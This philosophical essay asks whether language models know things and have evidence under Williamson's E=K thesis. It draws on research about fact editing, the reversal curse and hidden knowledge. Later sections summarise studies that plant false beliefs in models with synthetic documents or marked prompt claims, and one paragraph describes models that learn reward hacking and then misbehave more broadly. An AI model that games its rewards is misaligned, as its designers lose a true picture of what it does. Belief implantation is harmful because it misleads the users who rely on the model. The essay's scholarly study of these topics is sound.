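Hofweber and colleagues think a language model's reliably correct answers aren't enough to show that it knows things, because we can learn from something that knows nothing. A dictionary carries information about words, and tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife.

Cappelen and Dever defend the quick argument. They observe that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, and add that anything that reliably gets many different questions about a subject right has some knowledge of that subject. They offer this as a reasonable inference from evidence, not as a definition of knowledge. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, even though he might be innocent. Knowledge would also explain why models do well and let us predict where they will do well again. If Claude knows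 the capital of Spain, it probably knows other capitals too. Cappelen and Dever say that anyone who grants that Claude answers correctly but denies that it knows has to treat its success as an unexplained fluke.

That last claim is too strong. A dictionary's accuracy is no accident either, because the people who wrote it knew what the words meant. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise argues that models' apparent competence comes from the people who wrote their training texts, and that models give people access to knowledge without being knowers themselves.

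Cappelen and Dever point out, however, that models know many things that weren't in their training data and reject many things that were. If so, a model sorts and combines what it has processed, which makes it more like a well-read person than a dictionary. This seems a better argument for knowledge than correct answers alone. But the argument has to be made separately for each topic, because a model's reliability about capital cities does little to show that it knows when a small museum opened.

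A model's answers may also conflict with one another. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) questioned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, which answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't lay eggs. They concluded that the model didn't know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge has to fit with everything else the thinker believes, but did know it if a true belief with a good justification is enough. The model met the second standard because it gave a sound explanation when asked for one. Requiring complete consistency seems too strict, since few people would meet that standard. The conflict suggests that the model had a false belief about mammals in general, but it could still have known something about platypuses.

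A sceptic can also argue that knowledge requires justification, that justification requires evidence, and that a model has none. A model asked for the capital of Mongolia answers "Ulaanbaatar" even though nobody in the conversation has mentioned the city. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the model's disposition to continue text this way is itself evidence the model has. They compare it with a native speaker's feeling that a sentence is grammatical, which also comes from long exposure to a language.

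Someone who accepts E=K can't adopt this suggestion as it stands, because a disposition isn't a proposition, but they don't need it either. In Williamson's theory, a thinker doesn't have to collect evidence before knowing something. If the model knows that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, that proposition is part of its evidence, whether or not anything else supports it. We still have to explain how the model knows, and the reliability of the process that produced the answer would probably be a large part of the explanation.

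*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that models have a kind of "animal knowledge", which is reliable but comes without access to the reasons it is well founded. The paper treats this lack of access as a serious shortcoming compared with human reflection. Under E=K, though, animal knowledge would be enough for a model to have evidence, since Williamson says that animals have knowledge and doesn't require a thinker to be able to defend what it knows.

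### Looking inside the model

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that models can have what the philosopher Martin Davies called tacit knowledge. Suppose a network completes both "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to" with "Paris". It may have memorised the two sentences separately, or a single internal mechanism may produce both completions, along with every other answer about where the tower is. Davies counts only the shared mechanism as tacit knowledge. Researchers can tell the difference by altering parts of the network, because altering a shared mechanism changes all the answers about the tower, whereas altering a memorised sentence changes only one.

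Davies thought in 1990 that neural networks couldn't meet his conditions. A network represents the word "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so he saw no shared feature that could trigger the same mechanism each time. Budding replies that modern language models represent words with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers, so a model can handle related inputs in the same way even if no feature is identical.

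Budding's main evidence is a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J, an early language model. They first disrupted the model's internal activity until it got a fact wrong, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought back the right answer. Next, they changed some of its weights so that, for example, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model also gave the new location when questions were rephrased, and most of its answers about unrelated facts stayed the same.

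Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The edits didn't always carry over to rephrased questions and sometimes disturbed other facts. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the method may not show where a model stores a fact. GPT-J is also an old model, although Budding thinks it reasonable to assume that better models have tacit knowledge too.

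Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense. But the editing experiment shows that, if E=K, a model can have tacit knowledge without having evidence. After a successful edit, a single mechanism produces the answer "Rome", just as one produced "Paris" before. The edited model meets Davies's conditions as well as the original did, so by the same standard it tacitly knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The tower isn't in Rome, and the knowledge that E=K requires can't be false.

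Budding's argument still helps the case that models know, because it counters the suspicion that a model contains only memorised strings of words. A state that represents the tower's location and guides many different answers could be knowledge if its content is true and the model acquired it in a good way.

Some critics think that looking for such states is a mistake. The cognitive scientists Yildirim and Paul proposed that models have "instrumental knowledge", which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as knowledge of statistical connections that allow useful predictions. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, object that this treats language models as agents when they are only models. Murray Shanahan's related point in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) is that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything because at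 a fundamental level it only predicts sequences.

The argument from prediction isn't convincing by itself. The fact that a system predicts text doesn't show that it does nothing else, just as the fact that neurons pass on electrical signals doesn't show that brains don't think. The objection that models aren't agents is more serious. It assumes that only agents can know things, so a defender of E=K who thinks models have evidence has to show either that models are agents or that something can know without being an agent.

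Fierro and colleagues found expert opinion divided in a 2024 survey. About half of their 105 respondents were philosophers and just over a third were computer scientists.

| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they know things in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

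The remaining respondents in each group were undecided or gave no clear answer. The groups are small, and the 11% of philosophers who said yes are only about six people. The answers to the first question are out of date because they concern the models of 2024, but the gap between the two professions also appears in the answers about theory. Most people in both groups accepted that non-human entities can know things, so the gap doesn't come from a belief that only humans can.

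Respondents also rated five definitions of knowledge, and 84% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists disagreed with the one that Fierro and colleagues attributed to Williamson. We can learn little about E=K from this result, because the definition isn't really Williamson's. Fierro and colleagues call his view relativist, and in their version for models, a model knows whatever its "knowledge bank" includes, but Williamson holds that one can know only what is true.

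### Knowing without believing

If Williamson is right that knowing something requires believing it, a model that has no beliefs has no knowledge and therefore no evidence. Hofweber and colleagues argue that some models have no beliefs, even if their internal states represent the world.

One argument that pretraining doesn't give a language model beliefs starts from the claim that a belief, unlike other mental states, is defective if it is false. If you falsely believe that you are the head chef at a French restaurant, something is wrong with your belief, but nothing is wrong with merely imagining it. Pretraining adjusts a network's internal states only to match text. A state that represents the world falsely but predicts the text well does everything that pretraining selects for, so it isn't defective and therefore isn't a belief.

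Further training can change this. When people reward a model for truthful answers, truth can become a standard for its internal states, and Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model may well have beliefs. A model trained on texts chosen for their truth, or one suitably connected to a camera, may also have beliefs. They admit that human raters can reward only what they think is true.

Together with E=K, this argument about belief has an odd consequence. Suppose a network that has just finished pretraining already gives the right capital for every country. According to the argument, it has no beliefs, so it has no knowledge, and therefore no evidence, about capitals. Its developers then reward it for truthful answers about medicine and history. If this training makes truth the standard for all its internal states, the network immediately gains a large body of evidence about capitals,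 though the training didn't cover them. A critic could take this as a reason to doubt the argument about belief. It could also be a reason to doubt that knowledge requires belief, since the network's grasp of the capitals seems no better after the further training than before.

Most epistemologists accept that knowledge requires belief. But Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, in *Knowing That P without Believing That P* (2013), complain that epistemologists usually treat this as obvious instead of arguing for it. Budding mentions reasons why tacit knowledge in particular may not involve belief. People are often unaware of it, and they use it mostly for one purpose, such as forming sentences, whereas a belief can guide many kinds of thought and action.

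If a model could know without believing, it could have evidence more easily, but that evidence would be much less useful for evaluating the model. Suppose a model knows that a museum opened in 1935 and has no beliefs at all. Its evidence then includes that proposition, so the evidential probability that the museum opened before 1950 is 1. Ordinarily we would compare this probability with the thinker's credence. A person who knew the date but had a credence of only 0.6 that the museum opened before 1950 would be less confident than their evidence warrants. But a thinker with no beliefs presumably has no credences either, so we would have nothing to compare with the probability of 1. The assent formula would still produce a number, but it would describe how the model tends to answer, not how confident it is.

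One could assess the model's answers instead. If the model knows that the museum opened in 1935 but answers that it opened in 1960, its evidence rules out its answer. This is a real criticism of the output, but it doesn't show that the model has reasoned badly. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have credences but find the current evidence inconclusive, so there may actually be models that know things without having credences.

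### If models know nothing

Suppose the sceptics are right and language models know nothing. Then E=K implies that they have no evidence. A defender of E=K can accept this and say that no norm of updating applies to models. Applying the norm anyway would give absurd results. If a thinker has no evidence, its evidential probabilities are just its initial probabilities. The ideal model would therefore keep its initial probabilities whatever anyone typed, and a model that ignored every document would do better than one that read them carefully. So the defender of E=K should say that models are arational, like toasters.

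This option is consistent, but it rules out a useful kind of criticism. When a model ignores a correct page about a museum and invents a date, we would like to say that it has handled its evidence badly. On this view, we can say only that it has malfunctioned, like a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees.

Another option is to give models a functional substitute for evidence that plays a similar role without requiring knowledge. Many experimenters already do this. *BASIL* (2025) defines a model's "beliefs" as the probability estimates elicited from it, and belief updating as the change in those estimates when researchers add evidence to the prompt. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) likewise treats text in the context as evidence, and found that the updates of larger and more capable models were more consistent with the theorem. The models it tested had been through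 pretraining only, and Hofweber and colleagues think such models have no beliefs. So researchers can measure the substitute even where there may be no belief to assess.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with an ideal "rational receiver" of information. With two candidate answers, its law for how a model combines its earlier opinion with a new document amounts to this:

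final odds = (starting odds)^(1 + a) × strength of the document

For a rational receiver, a is 0. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.2 that the museum opened in 1935, which is odds of 1 to 4. It then reads a page that gives the year as 1935, which is eight times as likely if that year is right as if it is wrong. A rational receiver ends with odds of 8 to 4, or a probability of about 0.67. If a is −0.5, the model gives its earlier opinion too little weight, so the starting odds count as only 1 to 2. The final odds are then 8 to 2, or a probability of 0.8.

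This standard is precise, and it requires no view about whether models have minds. Keeling and Street note that for practical purposes, such as attaching useful percentages to a model's answers, the numbers needn't reflect real credences. The drawback is that such evidence need not be true. The calculation gives the same result in the good case, where the page is right, as in the bad case, where it is wrong. Under E=K, if a thinker learned the date from the page in the good case, the probability of that date on the thinker's evidence would be 1.

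One could bring the substitute closer to E=K by counting only truths that the model has taken in by a reliable process and can use in its answers. That would restore the difference between the two cases, but it would not explain why a system that knows nothing ought to be guided by these truths. The best explanation is probably that people build models to give accurate answers, so a model that has taken in a truth and fails to use it is defective for their purposes.

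*The Polite Liar* (2025) takes a similar view. It denies that models have beliefs or human-like knowledge, but still judges a model's statements by whether the model has warrant to make them. For example, if a model without access to tracking data tells a customer that a package will arrive on Tuesday, its statement is unjustified. Under E=K, though, that warrant can't be evidence unless somebody or something knows it, so the paper's view needs another account of warrant.

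The remaining option is that the evidence belongs to the people who use the model. They can learn from its output as a tracker learns from prints in the snow. If *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) is right, a model doesn't assert anything, so its answers aren't testimony. People can still gain knowledge by interpreting the answers as if a rational and cooperative speaker had produced them. But the paper raises the worry that someone who mistakes the answers for assertions may lose their justification for relying on them.

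This option fits E=K well, because people uncontroversially know things, but they often don't know the information the model relied on. A user who asks when the museum opened may see only the answer "1935". The user then knows what the model answered, and perhaps that it is usually right about such things, but not what the page said. So we can't judge from the user's evidence whether the model made good use of the page. The problem is worse when a model works alone. If it reads the page, concludes that the museum is about to turn a hundred and orders a cake, perhaps nobody will know about the page until the cake arrives.

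One could instead credit the evidence to the larger system, including the search tool and the stored documents. Shanahan allowed that it at least makes sense to say a whole dialogue system has beliefs, though he denied that the simple systems he discussed have any. But under E=K, the system has evidence only if it knows something, so someone who doubts that models know anything would need a reason to think that adding a search tool and documents produces a system that does.

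## Is the training data part of a model's evidence?

E=K doesn't make training data part of a model's evidence, though it is natural to think it is, since whatever the model can tell us about the world before a conversation starts comes from its training. Similarly, a historian's evidence is the facts she learned from the archives she read, not the archives themselves. A file that she read and completely forgot gives her no evidence, and neither do the claims in a forged letter that fooled her.

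A model's training data has both problems on a much larger scale. It contains novels, hoaxes, old population figures and mistakes. If one page gives a museum's opening year as 1935 and another gives 1953, they can't both be evidence, because they can't both be true.

Much of the text also leaves little trace in the model. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured how many simple facts a network can store and put the limit at about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. A model with 7 billion weights could then hold 14 billion bits. By the paper's estimate, that is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain, but it is only about a seventieth of a bit per word of a trillion-word corpus. Much of a corpus is repetition, so a model can lose many sentences without losing the information in them, but it can't keep everything.

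Exposure to a text isn't knowledge of what it says, so under E=K the training data as a whole isn't part of a model's evidence. At most, the evidence includes the truths the model learned well enough to know. Experiments on how models store and recall facts help show how well a model must learn something to know it, though they weren't designed to test E=K.

### Reciting a fact without being able to use it

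In an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on the same kinds of questions about the other half.

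The models had memorised the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each detail correctly more than 99% of the time. But when each person had only one biography, the models answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Over half of these correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. When each person had five biographies, each with different wording and sentence order, the score was 96.6%.

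Allen-Zhu and Li found the reason in the models' internal states. After training on single biographies, a model's state just after the name "Anya Briar Forger" carried almost no information about her employer, Meta. That information appeared only after the model had processed the other details. The model had apparently linked Meta to the whole sequence of facts rather than to Anya herself. Training on varied biographies led the models to attach every detail to the name.

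Anya doesn't exist, so strictly speaking nobody can know where she works, and no version of the model has evidence about it. But suppose a model stored a real person's biography in the same poor way. It could state her employer if given the sentences before it, but not if asked where she worked. Williamson's case for E=K starts from the uses of evidence, such as ruling out hypotheses, and a model can't use a stored sentence to rule out anything if it can't apply the sentence to a question. It therefore seems best not to count the stored sentence as evidence.

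Someone who thinks knowing takes only an accurate memory from a good source could disagree. A child who has to recite the alphabet from A to find out which letter follows Q does know which letter it is. But the child can start reciting on her own when asked, and these models couldn't.

Large models encounter most facts in many forms, so their failures are milder. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In the paper's terms, a model "encodes" a fact if it can supply the fact when given the original passage leading up to it. It "knows" the fact if it can also answer four questions about it that vary in wording and direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third when they answered without reasoning first.

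Obscure facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Of the facts it encoded, it could recall 84.6% of the popular ones directly, but only 63.3% of the obscure ones.

This use of "knows" is stricter than the ordinary one, because a person who gets one of four questions about a fact wrong may still know it. It is also laxer, because a model passes a question if more than half of its answers are right, so it can get three out of eight wrong and still count as knowing. The result also doesn't depend on how the model came by its answer. We can't simply infer a model's evidence from these percentages, but they do show that a true text can leave a trace that the model often fails to use.

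### Facts learned in one direction

Calderon and colleagues asked questions in both directions because of a failure that Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) described in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The largest version supplied the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. GPT-4 could name real celebrities' parents 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Models could answer in both directions if the sentence was in the context window.

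*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reported that the reversal curse remained even after training on trillions of tokens, and that training on reversed text as well reduced it. More recent models do much better. For facts it encoded, GPT-5 could answer 82.9% of questions in the original direction and 74% in reverse, and letting it reason first cut the gap from 9 points to 2. Calderon and colleagues also found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. In controlled experiments, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traced the failure to the order of words in training rather than to an inability to understand that "parent of" is the inverse of "child of".

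Whether a model that can answer in only one direction knows the fact depends partly on what counts as one proposition. If "the composer is Hawthorne" and "Hawthorne is the composer" express the same proposition, the model either knows it or doesn't, and we have to decide which question tests whether it does. If they express different propositions, the model can know one without the other.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found signs that models store the two directions separately, even after training that lets them answer both ways. In a small Gemma model, a simple classifier couldn't distinguish the relation between a fact and its reverse from the relation between two unrelated facts. But separate storage doesn't settle how many propositions there are, since a bilingual person may well store "snow is white" and "la neige est blanche" separately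 even though they mean the same thing.

How we count propositions makes no difference to evidential probability. Whatever follows logically from a thinker's evidence has a probability of 1 on that evidence. So if a model knows who Tom Cruise's mother is, the evidential probability that Tom Cruise is her child is 1. If the model assigns "Tom Cruise" hardly any probability when asked for her son's name, it has evidence that settles the question and fails to use it. This argument covers only questions whose answers follow from the model's evidence. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always give a valid inverse. For example, Hawthorne may be a composer without being the composer of everything.

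In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a billion-weight model's accuracy on reversed facts from almost zero to 50% without training it on any reversed facts. They only added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, so they can't make any answer about marriages more probable. If the model already knew the facts in the original direction, the extra training made it better at using the evidence it had, but didn't improve that evidence.

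### Answers that a model stores but doesn't give

A model can also give a wrong answer when its internal states favour the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three open models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book or who is married to whom. They collected 1,000 answers to each question and measured how well a given way of scoring the answers separated right from wrong:

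K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, so the question is harder than it looks. The example has two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. If each answer's score is the probability that the model, Gemma 2, will give it, "BMW" comes first and K is 3/8. Gekhman and colleagues also scored the answers with a probe, a simple classifier they had trained on other questions to predict from the model's internal states whether an answer is right. With the probe's scores, K is 8/8.

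Averaged over the three models, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on the models' output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never gave that answer in 1,000 attempts.

Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge, but it may not be knowledge in the sense E=K requires. A probe may be able to read the information even if it plays no part in how the model answers questions. But people often know a name that they can't bring to mind. An answer that never appears in 1,000 attempts isn't part of the model's evidence if knowing something requires being able to act on it, but it may be if an accurate memory of the right kind is enough.

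It would help to know whether the model itself can retrieve the stored answer. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared models with their reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, the models could give many right answers that they otherwise almost never gave. The benefit was no greater for questions that needed several steps than for simple ones. Even meaningless reasoning helped. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated many times, its accuracy on one test rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Real reasoning helped more, largely because the model recalled related facts that led it to the answer.

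Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts a reasoning model encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those it didn't encode. So the models seem to be remembering the answers rather than working them out. When a person remembers a name after a minute's thought, we say she knew it all along. If the same goes for models, such facts were already part of the model's evidence, and a quick wrong answer was a failure to use that evidence. By contrast, a model that proves a new theorem gains evidence.

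The related facts that a model recalls while reasoning may be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked them with a second model that could search the web, and found that reasoning with invented facts led to wrong final answers more often. When the final answer is right anyway, the model is like Smith in Gettier's story, who reasoned from a falsehood to a true conclusion. If the invented fact was essential to the answer, most philosophers would deny that the model knew the answer through this reasoning, though it could have known it beforehand.

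### Implanted falsehoods

Under E=K, a false statement in the training data can never become evidence, however thoroughly a model absorbs it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how thoroughly a model can absorb a false claim. They had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, as if a false claim were true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

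The models then used the false claims in tasks that didn't mention them, such as writing code for a smart oven. They kept most of the claims even when the researchers told them that they had just been trained on something false, and when another model argued against the claims for four turns. They were more likely to reject claims that flatly contradict basic science. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

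Slocum and colleagues also implanted 20 false and 20 true claims into one smaller model and trained probes to tell them apart. The probes caught most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones, including every one about events after the model's original training data ended.

These models are in something like Williamson's bad case, except that the deception is in the weights rather than in the input. If no probe can distinguish a plausible falsehood from a plausible truth, then probing alone can't show which of them is evidence. Under E=K, we would also have to check the claims against the world.

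Under E=K, a model that has absorbed a false claim still has whatever else it knows as evidence. In one of the experiments, a reasoning model that had absorbed the claim about cakes mentioned that 350°F is common advice, but settled on 450°F. If it knew that 350°F was common advice, that was part of its evidence and favoured the right temperature. A fallback proposition, such as that many documents give 450°F, would support 450°F, but only if the model knew it, and models often can't say where they learned something. So the model's confidence in 450°F may well have gone against its evidence, even though it fitted the documents it had just processed.

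The true claims are harder to judge. Suppose a developer uses the same method to implant the truth that a museum opened in 1935. The method works about as well for a plausible falsehood, but that doesn't show that the model is right only by luck, since pupils who would believe a lying teacher still learn from honest ones. On theories that deny knowledge when the belief could easily have been false, it matters why the developer chose this claim. The model can know the date if she checked the museum's records first and would not have implanted a falsehood, but not if she picked one of several dates at random. On a theory that considers only how reliable the method is, the answer depends on whether the method is described as "implanting claims" or "implanting claims that a careful developer has checked".

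*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) bears on how much implanted claims resemble beliefs. It examines reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training tasks to earn rewards without doing what the designers wanted. Learning to do this can make a model misbehave more widely. Jose and Stastny first trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models then described it favourably, but they still misbehaved widely after learning to do it. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can add new associations predictably but have trouble overriding old ones. So even if a model consistently says that something is true, the rest of its behaviour may not follow. If knowing requires believing, this matters for implanted truths as well as falsehoods.

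Sutradhar and Roger (2026, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*) trained a single model to accept whatever claim appeared between two special markers in its instructions. In simple tests with claims not used in training, the original model treated the marked claims as its own knowledge 9% of the time. The new model did so 65% of the time after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. Even when a marked claim is true, the new model doesn't seem to know it, because it would have accepted the opposite just as readily.

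They also found that implanting a claim with its own set of documents, as Slocum and colleagues did, made a model worse at telling real things from invented ones. If the damage is severe enough, the model may lose some of its true evidence.

### Learning from frequency, with no trace of the source

Most of what a model gets right comes from texts that repeat the same thing, not from deliberate implanting, and the model usually can't identify those texts. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) calls this "source amnesia", after a human failing, and gives the example of Llama 2, which cited a nonexistent article as the source of an answer and summarised it.

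Forgetting a source doesn't by itself destroy knowledge, though inventing one is a fault. Few adults can say where they learned that Paris is the capital of France, but they still know it. Williamson doesn't require thinkers to be able to defend what they know, so under E=K a model that retains no trace of its sources can still have plenty of evidence.

Frequency could be a worse problem, because a model that repeats whatever most texts claim will also repeat popular myths. On many subjects, though, texts agree because the facts caused them to agree. Thousands of pages name Ulaanbaatar as the capital of Mongolia because it is the capital, so a model that learned this from their frequency learned it indirectly from the fact. People learn most geography in a similar way. Where a myth is common, a model that answers correctly may know the answer, but frequency won't explain how it knows.

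The quality of a source, as well as how often a claim appears, can affect what a model learns, even if the model can't name the source afterwards. Slocum and colleagues mention earlier research in which models given conflicting claims favoured the more frequent ones, and other research in which they favoured sources that looked trustworthy. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that models stored more knowledge when each training text began with the name of the website it came from. The models apparently learned which sites were rich in facts and gave them priority.

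The hardest cases are obscure facts. Suppose a model has learned from ten websites that a small museum opened in 1935. In one version, the websites took the date from the museum's records. In the other, nine of them copied the first, whose author guessed and happened to be right. The model plausibly knows the date in the first version, but in the second it is right only by luck. Yet if the ten pages are word for word the same in both versions, and the training run is otherwise identical, the weights will be identical too. So under E=K, two models with the same weights can have different evidence. A reader who finds that unacceptable has a reason to reject E=K, but has the same reason to reject Williamson's verdict that a person who sees blood on a knife has different evidence from a person who only seems to see it.

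### Are the weights a prior?

Researchers often describe language models in Bayesian terms. They treat a model's opinions before the prompt as its prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns before new evidence arrives, and they treat the prompt as the evidence. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* relied on this picture, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) fits it easily. The latter found that the more often a subject appeared in training, the more likely a model was to answer from memory instead of from new information in its prompt, which looks like a strong prior outweighing the evidence.

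Under E=K, whatever a model comes to know in training is part of its evidence, so it is a mistake to treat training as setting the prior and only the prompt as supplying evidence. If a model learned in training that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, and knows it, that proposition already has an evidential probability of 1. It would be odd if the same truth were evidence when it came from the prompt but not when it came from a textbook in the training data. The initial probability function has to come before all evidence, and therefore before training.

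No checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved at some point in training) can serve as that function. Before training, the weights are random numbers, so the network's outputs don't indicate which hypotheses are plausible. After some training, the network may begin to represent propositions, but the texts that teach it what "capital" and "Mongolia" mean also teach it facts about capitals and Mongolia. There is probably no stage at which it understands the hypotheses but knows nothing. This problem isn't specific to networks, since Williamson doesn't identify the initial function with the actual starting beliefs of any thinker, such as a newborn child.

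This makes E=K much harder to apply. A researcher who treats the weights as a prior can use a few queries to measure a model's credence before and after it reads a document, then check whether the change was the right size. The method works even if models know nothing. Under E=K, the researcher can't say what the credence should have been without knowing what the model knew beforehand and what the initial probability function is. Nobody has a full list of what any model knows, or an agreed way to calculate the initial function.

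On the other hand, treating the weights as a prior makes it difficult to criticise a model's starting point. Someone who thinks any consistent prior is permissible can't fault the model that has absorbed the claim about 450°F, as long as it adjusts correctly to each new recipe. Someone who accepts E=K can object that the claim was never evidence, and that what the model does know may support 350°F. They can also object when a model knows a fact from training but gives it a credence of only 0.7.

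Treating the weights as a prior can also lead us to count the same evidence twice. In the earlier example of a rational receiver, a page that gave 1935 as the museum's opening year multiplied the odds by eight, raising the probability from 0.2 to about 0.67. Suppose a model makes this change during training, and a user later pastes the same page into the prompt. If we treat 0.67 as a prior and the page as new evidence, the odds should rise eightfold again, from 2:1 to 16:1, for a probability of about 0.94. But the model has no more information than before. A careful Bayesian would avoid the mistake by saying that the page was already taken into account, which in effect admits that training can provide evidence.

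A defender of E=K can still use the measurements. When a well-informed person reads a newspaper, we can call her opinions beforehand her prior relative to that newspaper, even though they rest on everything she has already learned. Likewise, we can call a model's credences before a prompt its prior relative to that prompt. On this view, those credences result from an earlier update that may have gone well or badly, and we can ask separately whether they match what the model knows.

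## Are the prompt and the retrieved documents part of a model's evidence?

The context window can give a model information that its training couldn't, such as yesterday's news or a user's allergies. Under E=K, the evidence this adds is whatever propositions the model comes to know by reading the text, not the text itself. If models can't know anything, the context adds no evidence. Otherwise, what it adds depends on the passage, its source and what the model does with it.

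### Content, report and attribution

Suppose a search adds a page to the window. Its heading identifies it as the museum's own history, and it contains the sentence "The museum opened in 1935." A reader could learn three propositions from it:

- The content: the museum opened in 1935.
- The report: the page gives 1935 as the opening year.
- The attribution: the museum's own history gives 1935 as the opening year.

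The report is true as long as the sentence is there. The content and the attribution can each be true or false.

| The page in the window | Content | Report | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine history with the right year | True | True | True |
| Genuine history with a misprint | False | True | True |
| Forgery with the wrong year | False | True | False |
| Forgery whose author guessed the right year | True | True | False |

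Under E=K, none of the false propositions in the table can be evidence, and a true one is evidence only if it is known. For example, readers who trust the lucky forger believe the right date but don't know it, so the date isn't part of their evidence.

As in the good and bad cases, the four pages could be identical word for word and still give the same model different evidence. If the model believes the genuine, correct page, it can have the content as evidence. If it believes the forgery with the wrong year, it has at most the report as evidence, and perhaps not even that, given Kelly's challenge.

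So a developer with a complete record of the computation couldn't tell from that record alone what the model's evidence was. She would also have to find out when the museum opened and who wrote the page. Williamson accepts the parallel consequence for people. A zoo visitor who sees a mule cleverly painted to look like a zebra thinks his evidence includes the fact that he saw a zebra, and he is in no position to know that it doesn't.

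One objection to the thesis is that evidence should guide us, and we can't follow evidence we can't identify. Williamson replies that rival theories have the same problem, since even our own minds can be hard to observe. This reply is weaker for language models, because a developer can print everything in the context window and could therefore list the model's evidence if the text itself were the evidence. The model might not be able to list it, however, since it can overlook a sentence in its own window.

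Models seem able to learn what a document reports, even when they would reject its content. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, asked six models to copy out the sentence in a passage that answered a question. The models did this about as well when the passage contradicted the answer they had given from memory, even if the passage was absurd, like one that attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to an alien dance party. This shows that models can identify what a passage reports when asked to, but it doesn't show that they do so unasked.

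### When reading a claim is enough to know it

Philosophers call what we learn on somebody else's word "testimony." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists Williamson among the defenders of the principle that if a speaker knows something and a hearer comes to believe it on the speaker's word, then the hearer knows it too, provided the hearer has no undefeated defeater. A defeater is an indication that the testimony is false or unreliable, and it is undefeated if nothing else the hearer has cancels it out. In the good museum case, the staff know the date from their records, the model believes their page, and nothing counts against it. So the model knows the date, and the date becomes part of its evidence.

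Some defenders of this principle add that a hearer can learn something from testimony only if the speaker knows it. This would matter for pages that language models have written. Suppose a model that knows nothing summarises the museum's records correctly. On this view, nobody could learn the date from its summary by testimony.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist teacher suggests that people can pass on knowledge they don't have themselves. Stella doesn't believe that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, so she doesn't know it, but she teaches it to her class because it is in the textbooks. Her pupils still seem to learn it from her, probably because the claim reached them by a reliable route from someone who knew it. A careful summary could be part of such a route.

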